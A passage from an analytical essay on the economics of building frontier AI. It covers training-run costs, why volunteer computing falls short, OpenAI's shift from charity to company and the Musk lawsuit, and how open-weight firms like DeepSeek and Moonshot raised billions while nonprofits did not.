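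If Sutskever's dates are right, the cost of computing explains little about OpenCog's early years. The project started in 2008, when a small laboratory could still compete, and its main expense was programmers.

### Why the money has to come at once

Not all of the most capable models of 2026 needed enormous training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do.

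By Epoch AI's cost formula, a run of 10^24 calculations costs $1.6 million to $3.7 million at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour. With the same chips and price, a run a hundred times larger (10^26 calculations) would take 80 million chip-hours and cost $160 million at 35% utilisation, or 187 million chip-hours and $374 million at 15%.

Kaplan gave 10^26 as an upper limit, so most of the Claude runs would cost less on these assumptions. Even the lower price is more than Ai2 spent in 2024.

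A charity could not solve this by spreading the cost over many years. With $6.7 million a year, it could rent 384 of these chips, the same number BigScience used, around the clock. The run would take almost 24 years at the higher efficiency. A company with 40,000 chips could finish in 12 weeks. Both would pay $160 million, but the charity's model would be about two decades out of date.

The company also has to secure nearly all the money before it starts. An owner of 40,000 connected chips will want a firm contract, and a team that runs out of money after eight weeks has a model only two-thirds trained. OpenCog could stretch a small grant by hiring fewer programmers, but a large training run offers much less room to economise.

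### Why spare home computers are a poor substitute

Volunteers have lent their computers to science for decades. In SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, millions of people used their computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien life. Each computer could analyse its piece of the recording independently. If one dropped out, only its own piece was delayed, and the organisers could send that piece to someone else.

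Training a neural network is different because the machines have to keep exchanging results. In the usual method, each machine takes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The machines then average these changes so they all start the next step with the same model.

The connections between home computers are far too slow for this. To train a model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of Teuken-7B, each machine has to send about 14 gigabytes after every step, at two bytes per parameter. The table assumes 100,000 steps and plausible but invented connection speeds, and that the calculations themselves take no time.

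| | Home connection | Link inside a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Upload speed | 20 million bits a second | 400 billion bits a second |
| Time to send 14 gigabytes | 93 minutes | 0.28 seconds |
| Time for 100,000 steps | Almost 18 years | Under 8 hours |

Unreliable machines add to the delay. If 1,000 volunteers took part and each computer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a step, because someone closed a laptop or lost the connection, only 37% of steps would finish without a failure (0.999^1,000). The organisers could continue without the missing machines, but they would need software to handle constant departures and detect wrong results, including deliberate ones.

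Memory is another limit. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times that much. A good graphics card for a home computer has perhaps 32 gigabytes. Volunteers would have to split each copy of the model among dozens of machines, which would need to exchange results during each training step.

Engineers can reduce the traffic by having each computer take 500 steps on its own before the group averages the results. The 100,000 steps then need only 200 exchanges, and the sending time falls from 18 years to 13 days. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each step, and every machine still has to hold its share of the model. Some venture-funded start-ups now train models across distant machines in this way.

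Home computers are much more useful for testing finished models or running many small experiments than for training large models. But Sutskever thought running small experiments in parallel contributed little to progress. EleutherAI had plenty of volunteers but still trained its large models on borrowed clusters.

### The billion dollars that OpenAI announced

OpenAI is the most important case for the cost argument because it began as a charity. When it launched in December 2015, the nonprofit promised to work openly with other institutions and publish research. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk told them to announce a commitment of $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give.

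OpenAI (2024) said in a March statement that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total, roughly $135 million, was under 14% of the announced sum. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives Musk's share as $38 million.

This shortfall is evidence of the danger of depending on one donor as much as of a limit on what charities can raise. Musk had promised to fill any gap, but he stopped paying in 2017 during a dispute over who would control OpenAI. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

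OpenAI's expenses in 2017 were also low enough for a charity to afford. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its total. Its rival DeepMind, which Google owned, spent $442 million in total, 14 times as much as OpenAI. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

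The founders were therefore worried mainly about later years. In OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman's notes from November 2017 give $150 million as the most OpenAI would need in 2018. He added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Costs later rose even more than forecast. OpenAI's costs in 2025 alone were $34 billion, though that includes much besides hardware.

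Musk doubted that donors would give $10 billion. According to Brockman's notes, he complained that people named as supporters on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing, and said donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the target. The founders tried to raise more. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk they could convince reputable people that AGI was possible within ten years. Those people had some appetite for donating, he wrote, but a "very large appetite for investments".

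Brockman's observation links cost to ownership. OpenAI wanted billions because computing was expensive, and people who would donate only a little were willing to invest a lot because they could own part of the result.

The founders also considered selling tokens to raise the $10 billion, almost 280 times the $36 million that SingularityNET's sale had raised a month earlier. Musk at first agreed, then warned of "a massive loss of credibility", by which time the other founders had lost interest too. Musk preferred to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately. The others refused, and Musk left in February 2018. That December he wrote to them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

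### Capped profits, then ordinary shares

In March 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a company under its control. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Altman later said that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by early 2023.

The company could also offer staff a share in its success, which a charity cannot do. Brockman had told Musk in 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay.

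In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. Conventional shares replaced those with capped returns. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted long-standing limits on raising capital and gave Microsoft a stake worth about $135 billion. The percentages held by the two large owners, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, have since fallen, probably because OpenAI has sold new shares.

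| Owner | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.3% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But in April 2026 all but one of the Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board, so its oversight is not very independent.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The New York Times called it the largest charity in the United States, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its holdings. Selling 1% of those holdings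 would raise $1.67 billion, over 11 times what Ai2 spends in a year. At least one charity could therefore pay for an open frontier model, although it would be funding a competitor to OpenAI, the source of its wealth.

### Musk's account and the lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He argues that its leaders wanted profit and control and betrayed the charity he had paid for. His lawyers relied on Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which said that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that turning it into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

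OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts. It said that Brockman and Sutskever had been discussing whether to promise Musk that they would stay with the nonprofit, and had decided against a promise they might break. In the notes, their first choice was a company with suitable controls, followed by a well-funded nonprofit, and then leaving to start something else.

An email that OpenAI itself released gives the critics better evidence. In it, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman in September 2017 that they had let "the idea of financial return" influence their decisions during the negotiations. Musk had wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Everyone in the dispute cared about control or money to some extent.

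OpenAI chose which emails to publish and did so to defend itself in court. But Musk wrote some of the strongest passages about cost, years before he sued. His demand for billions a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that Altman and Brockman invented the need for investors.

High costs do not justify every later change, however. Microsoft committed its $13 billion to OpenAI while investors' profits were still capped, so an expensive laboratory could raise a great deal of money without offering unlimited returns. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the new structure to raise more. "Not For Private Gain", a letter from a group of critics, replied that the charity should keep control regardless of how many shares it received in exchange.

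Cost also does not fully explain why OpenAI became less open. While Musk was still involved, Sutskever told him that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever thought everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but that this did not require publishing how it worked.

The trial did not settle the dispute about motives. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, OPB reported. Musk had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

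The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, according to the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Law professor Shubha Ghosh explained in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that such appeals are very rare because the rule is usually clear. The courts may therefore never decide whether OpenAI's leaders wronged the charity.

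### How quickly old abilities become cheap

Better methods let developers reach the same result with fewer calculations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet's 2012 results with one forty-fourth of the calculations. Over the same period, the historical trend of Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, so the cost of matching AlexNet would have fallen by a factor of about 484.

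Algorithmic progress has since become much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with about 1.7-fold in the AlexNet study. The paper places models and tests on one numerical scale, so researchers can compare models that were never given the same tests.

At that rate, and with no change in chip prices, the cost of matching a model that now takes 10^26 calculations would fall as follows:

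| When the developer starts | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|
| Now | $160–374 million |
| One year later | $27–62 million |
| Two years later | $4.4–10.4 million |
| Three years later | $0.7–1.7 million |

A group with EleutherAI's budget could pay for the run after three years. High costs therefore delay small groups more than they permanently exclude them, at least when the goal is to match an existing model. A model three years behind may be enough for a university that wants to study how models work, but a group that hopes to build the first AGI would gain little from matching others' results three years late.

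The leading companies use better methods too, and they use what they save to make further progress. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability. This helps a small group with a good idea, but only if it can also learn the ideas that companies have kept secret.

### Experiments and salaries

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This can be true even if training runs are fairly small, because researchers also need compute to discover a good method in the first place.

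Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas for improving a model and tests each with a thousandth of the computation used in the final training run. Together, the tests cost as much as the final run. Some improvements disappear as models grow, so the team retests the best 20 with a tenth of the final run's computation, which costs twice as much as the final run. Testing has then cost three times as much as training the model that the public will see, not counting failed runs and repeats.

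Ai2 estimated that exploratory work takes up 82% of the training effort on some of its own projects, which implies an even higher ratio. If the final run costs $160 million and makes up the other 18%, the experiments cost about $730 million. If the final run costs $374 million, they cost about $1.7 billion.

Salaries can also exceed the cost of a training run. A hypothetical team of 500 people who each cost $800,000 a year would need $400 million a year. In 2017, OpenAI already expected computing to become its main expense, but about three-quarters of its spending that year went on things other than cloud computing. That July, Sutskever told Musk that the team was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas".

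Small groups can save money on experiments if others publish their results, including the failures. A team that knew which 20 of the 1,000 ideas were worth testing at a larger size would skip the first round, but it would still need $320 million for the second round and $160 million for the final run.

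## Whether openness, ownership or technical approach explains the gap

EleutherAI and OpenCog differ from Anthropic in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference put investors off. Comparing organisations that are alike in most respects is a better test. If investors avoid openness itself, a company that gives its models away should raise little money even when it sells shares. If they mainly want equity, that company should raise money easily, while a nonprofit with similar technology should not. If they care most about the technical approach, companies that tried something other than language models should have struggled to raise money even if they sold shares.

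### Open-weight companies against nonprofits

DeepSeek says it is pursuing AGI. It releases the weights of its models and for years refused outside money. In June 2026 it closed its first funding round, raising around ¥50 billion (about $7.5 billion). Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the largest backer was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with about ¥20 billion.

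A founder's own money is weak evidence of what investors want, so it should be excluded from the total. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (Liu, 2026) puts the round at ¥51 billion, including about ¥10 billion from the technology company Tencent, ¥5 billion from the battery maker CATL and its affiliates, and just under ¥1 billion from a state AI fund. Excluding the contributions from Liang and the state fund leaves about ¥30 billion ($4.4 billion), more than 1,400 times EleutherAI's yearly budget.

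DeepSeek raised about twice as much in a second round that autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the reported total at ¥105.5 billion and the company's valuation at ¥615.5 billion. State investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, according to Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. Some of the money may therefore have been invested more to give China its own AI suppliers than to make a profit. Other investors still supplied about ¥77 billion, though many of them are phone, car and internet companies that may want to use the models.

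DeepSeek is not the only company to raise billions this way:

- Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion. It had asked for $1 billion to $2 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), which gives the valuation in Singapore dollars in its headline.
- Mistral, a French company that releases some of its models and sells others, announced €1.7 billion in September 2025. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the round.
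- Reflection AI, an American start-up founded by two former DeepMind researchers, announced $2 billion in October 2025, with Nvidia as lead investor. It promised open weights but had not yet released a large model.

Ai2 also trains language models and publishes more about them than any of these companies does about theirs. Moonshot's July round alone was about 24 times Ai2's total spending in 2024.

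Investors do not seem to have valued Moonshot lower for being open either. In mid-June its annualised revenue had just passed $300 million, with over 70% of it from developers who pay to connect their own programs to the model (Yang (2026), in *消息称 Kimi 估值涨至 315 亿美元*). A $35 billion valuation is about 117 times that revenue. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is about 31 times its annualised revenue, calculated as four times its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Young companies usually get higher multiples because investors expect faster growth, so the difference does not show that investors prefer openness, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they avoid it.

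The comparison with Ai2 is flawed because the nonprofits are also more open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the open-source definition requires. DeepSeek and Ai2 therefore differ both in whether they sell shares and in how much they release, and either difference could matter to an investor.

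Hugging Face, which sells shares and releases open models, helps to separate the effects of openness and ownership. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) counts its SmolLM models as open source because they come with data and code. The company raised $235 million in 2023 at a valuation of $4.5 billion, but its investors were paying mainly for the website where developers share models, and SmolLM is a small part of the business. No company has yet raised billions to build leading models and publish everything needed to reproduce them.

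### What the shareholders own

Anyone can download DeepSeek's published models, and an investor who owns part of the company has no special right to them but does have a stake in its other assets.

One of these is its staff. Liang told investors at a meeting that he could compromise on anything except keeping the team together. The June funding round gave employees share options, which he said had greatly reduced the risk of employees leaving. EleutherAI has no shares to offer its staff when richer companies try to hire them.

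These remarks come from a leaked transcript, and DeepSeek did not respond when Liu asked it to confirm them. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks from the meeting published by the Chinese outlet elsewhere, warns that some wording may differ slightly from the original. The published versions agree on the main points.

DeepSeek also has servers and the skill to run them cheaply. Anyone may host its models, but Liang said few competitors have both the will and the ability to match its running costs. He sets prices to recover the cost of a new batch of servers in about ten months, and calls this a reasonable profit.

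It could be a very good profit. Take a server that costs $300,000 (an invented figure) and earns $30,000 a month after running costs. If competition halves its earnings every year, it will bring in:

- $360,000 in the first year
- $180,000 in the second
- $90,000 in the third
- $45,000 in the fourth

The total is $675,000, more than twice the purchase price. The surplus still has to cover research and training, which may cost far more than the servers. Dina (2026) noted in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that open-weight AI was losing money even as investors competed to fund it. One Chinese investor who had negotiated with DeepSeek told Liu that he admired its technology but did not invest, partly because it had not explained how it would make money or how its backers could eventually sell their shares.

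The company also keeps its unreleased training data and decides when, or whether, to release the weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, anyone who wanted to use the model had to go through Moonshot.

Liang has said that DeepSeek does not keep a stronger model for itself while releasing a weaker one, according to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). But he promised only that the best models would probably stay open (Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026)). An open-weight company can therefore still stop releasing its models, and its shareholders could profit if it did, whereas a nonprofit's funders would not profit if it stopped publishing.

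This supports a narrower version of the ownership argument. Investors funded companies that publish their models, even though it is hard to capture the returns from a published model, because the model was only part of what they were buying.

### Vicarious and GoodAI

The opposite comparison is with a company that had shares but used different technology. Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010, tried to build general intelligence by imitating the structure of the brain's visual cortex. It was for-profit and mostly closed, so neither openness nor a lack of shares can explain how it fared.

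Vicarious had little trouble finding investors at first, raising $40 million in 2014 from a group that included Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and another $50 million in 2017. That year its researchers reported in *Science* that their system read text in photographs better than a deep neural network trained on 300 times as much data. But the company never turned this into a general system, and moved into robotics instead. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious for about $100 million, so its backers probably made little or nothing.

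DeepMind is a fairer comparison for those sums than DeepSeek, because investors in 2014 did not put billions into any AI laboratory. Like Vicarious, DeepMind was founded in 2010, wanted to build AGI and sold shares, but it used deep neural networks. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, two months before Vicarious announced its $40 million. DeepMind had recently shown a program that learned to play several Atari video games from the images on the screen. The two companies were roughly alike in ownership and date, but DeepMind was worth far more. Its team and its demonstration may have mattered as much as its technical approach.

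GoodAI, a Prague company that also aimed at general AI, relied on its founder, Marek Rosa, who had made his money from video games and put in $10 million in 2014. Liang likewise funded DeepSeek from his hedge fund before he took outside money. Funding the work themselves let both founders ignore investors' preferences for years. DeepSeek then produced models that attracted about thirty outside backers, while GoodAI produced nothing comparable and later built a game whose characters run on language models. But Rosa had much less money to spend, so the outcome is not a fair test of his ideas.

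By 2026, the right founders could raise billion-dollar rounds despite an unusual technical approach, as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence did. No nonprofit building language models had nearly that much funding.

### Nous Research and Prime Intellect

Two American start-ups are harder to classify because they combine venture funding with some practices of volunteer projects. Nous Research grew out of an online community that adapted other developers' open models. In April 2025, the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm led a $50 million round that reportedly valued the company's future tokens at $1 billion. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing from many providers, announced in early 2025 that it had raised $15 million from investors led by Founders Fund.

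Both companies wanted to train models on machines in many places, so that a community could pool its computing instead of borrowing a supercomputer. Prime Intellect's first large attempt, INTELLECT-1, finished in November 2024 and used computing that thirty contributors supplied in five countries. The sites exchanged compressed results only about every 100 training steps, so ordinary internet connections were enough.

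The contributors were not using spare laptops, though. The network consisted of up to 14 machines with eight data-centre chips each, or 112 chips in total. The model was also small by the standards of leading companies. It had 10 billion parameters and learned from about a trillion pieces of text. A common rule of thumb gives the size of the run:

Calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text = 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22

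INTELLECT-1's training run was about 1,700 times smaller than a run of 10^26 calculations. Under the assumptions that put the larger run at $160 million to $374 million, INTELLECT-1 would have cost roughly $100,000 to $220,000 on a rented cluster. The experiment showed that the method works over long distances, but not that a community can use it to avoid the high cost of a leading model.

Prime Intellect's later work suggests the opposite. It made INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, by further training an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu on 512 chips in a single cluster. Nous's best-known models, the Hermes series, also began as other companies' open weights. In 2025 Nous started training its own 40-billion-parameter model across a network, but that is less than a quarter of the size of BLOOM.

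Nous and Prime Intellect raised far more than EleutherAI has in a year, as we would expect if ownership explained the gap. But DeepSeek's June round was 150 times as large as Nous's and 500 times as large as Prime Intellect's. All three companies build open-weight language models and can sell shares to investors, so most of the difference between them must come from their results, the scale of their plans, and the money their backers had available.

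### The cases in one table

The table's rows separate language models from other approaches, and its columns separate organisations that can sell shares from those that cannot. Most of the amounts are single funding rounds, not yearly budgets.

| | Can sell shares | Cannot sell shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models** | DeepSeek: ¥51 billion (June 2026), then ¥105.5 billion (autumn 2026)<br>Moonshot AI: $3.5 billion (2026)<br>Reflection AI: $2 billion (2025)<br>Mistral: €1.7 billion (2025)<br>Nous Research: $50 million (2025)<br>Prime Intellect: $15 million (2025) | Ai2: $145.4 million spent (2024)<br>EleutherAI: budget under $3 million (2025) |
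| **Other approaches** | AMI Labs: over $1 billion (2026)<br>Ineffable Intelligence: over $1 billion (2026)<br>Vicarious: $40 million (2014)<br>GoodAI: $10 million from its founder (2014) | Astera Institute: over $1 billion committed (2026)<br>SingularityNET: $36 million in tokens (2017) |

Every organisation that raised more than a billion dollars from outside investors could sell them shares. The Astera Institute is the only one with a large sum that did not rely on selling shares, and its money comes from the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. A single rich donor can fund work that investors will not, as Paul Allen did for Ai2 on a smaller scale, but other projects cannot count on finding one.

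The left-hand column also shows that shares alone do not explain the gap, since Prime Intellect is in the same box as DeepSeek, and GoodAI is in the same box as AMI Labs. Moonshot's history is a better guide to what else matters, because its legal form, openness and approach stayed the same. On 30 June 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of $31.5 billion. On 17 July it unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August it had reportedly opened another round at $50 billion (TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026)). That was an asking price, but a rise of more than half in about five weeks is strong evidence that investors respond to results.

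The high cost of research affects projects in both columns. Liang told investors that computing power was DeepSeek's main constraint and that the company had shelved several lines of research for lack of it. Yang said DeepSeek doubled its second funding round partly because the price of Nvidia's chips kept rising. Ai2 faces the same prices, but it had to look for another grant, while DeepSeek could pay them by selling a 17.3% stake.

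These are only fourteen cases, and nobody assigned them to the boxes at random. Investors picked the companies they expected to succeed, so some of the money in the left-hand column went to talented teams that would have done well under any arrangement. Founders who want to build a leading model also know they will need billions, so they start a company, while those who want to study models are more content with a nonprofit. EleutherAI's low budget partly reflects what its members decided to do. The large sums also come mostly from 2025 and 2026, when investors were unusually eager to fund AI of any kind.

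### Why companies give models away

A company with billions from investors could keep its models private, and most American ones do. Moonshot had a practical reason to release Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's capacity would allow. Moonshot earns nothing directly from those users, but developers who get used to the model may pay for the next one during its first weeks.

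Openness can also help a company keep its researchers, who like other people to see their work. Liang said that openness gives DeepSeek's staff a sense of achievement and holds the team together. Lerner and Tirole found a similar motive among open-source programmers, although here the company benefits too.

Other companies release models to help sell products or services used with them. Nvidia makes chips, and developers who build on its Nemotron models need hardware to run them. Lambert describes these models as nearly open source, with much of the training data included. Amazon, which released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, rents out computers.

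A free model can also hurt competitors that earn most of their money by selling access to models, because a good free substitute forces them to lower their prices. Liang admitted that competitors were certainly not pleased when DeepSeek cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been. A free release does less damage to companies that earn their money from advertising or chips, which is one reason Meta could afford to give Llama away.

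Meta's commitment to open models has weakened. SemiAnalysis calls its Llama 2, released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. By early 2026, Tan and colleagues described a turn from Llama to closed models. The turn seems incomplete, because Lambert still listed Meta among the open-weight developers in October, naming its newer Muse models alongside Llama. But he listed whole model families, which does not establish that Meta releases its strongest models. Amazon has since overtaken Meta as the source of the best American open-weight model. Meta still contributes in 2026, but open projects can no longer rely on it for the leading free model.

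### Three months behind the closed models

Well-funded open-weight companies now stay close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on an index combining many tests. The lag is the number of days between that closed model's release and a later date.

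On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days |
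| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open release. Part of the original 64 days came from Moonshot's delay in publishing the weights. It was already selling the model 12 days before it published them, so its engineers were at most 52 days behind.

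Other measurements give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. All the measurements cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer.

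A lag of three or four months is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the ownership argument. A closed laboratory has only a few months to sell a capability before a free model matches it, yet investors value these laboratories at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. One explanation, from Interconnects, is that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. On this account, investors are paying for a laboratory's ability to get ahead again, which depends more on its staff and chips than on keeping any one model secret.

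The short lag is much weaker evidence about community-run projects, because companies with billions of dollars, or with a parent that has them, built all five models in the table. Ai2's models, by Lambert's account, are well behind even others of the same size, and EleutherAI no longer tries to compete. Volunteers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, study it and adapt it, which gives them a far better starting point than they had in 2020. But they cannot retrain it from scratch without the data, and they have no say in what Moonshot builds next or whether it releases the result.
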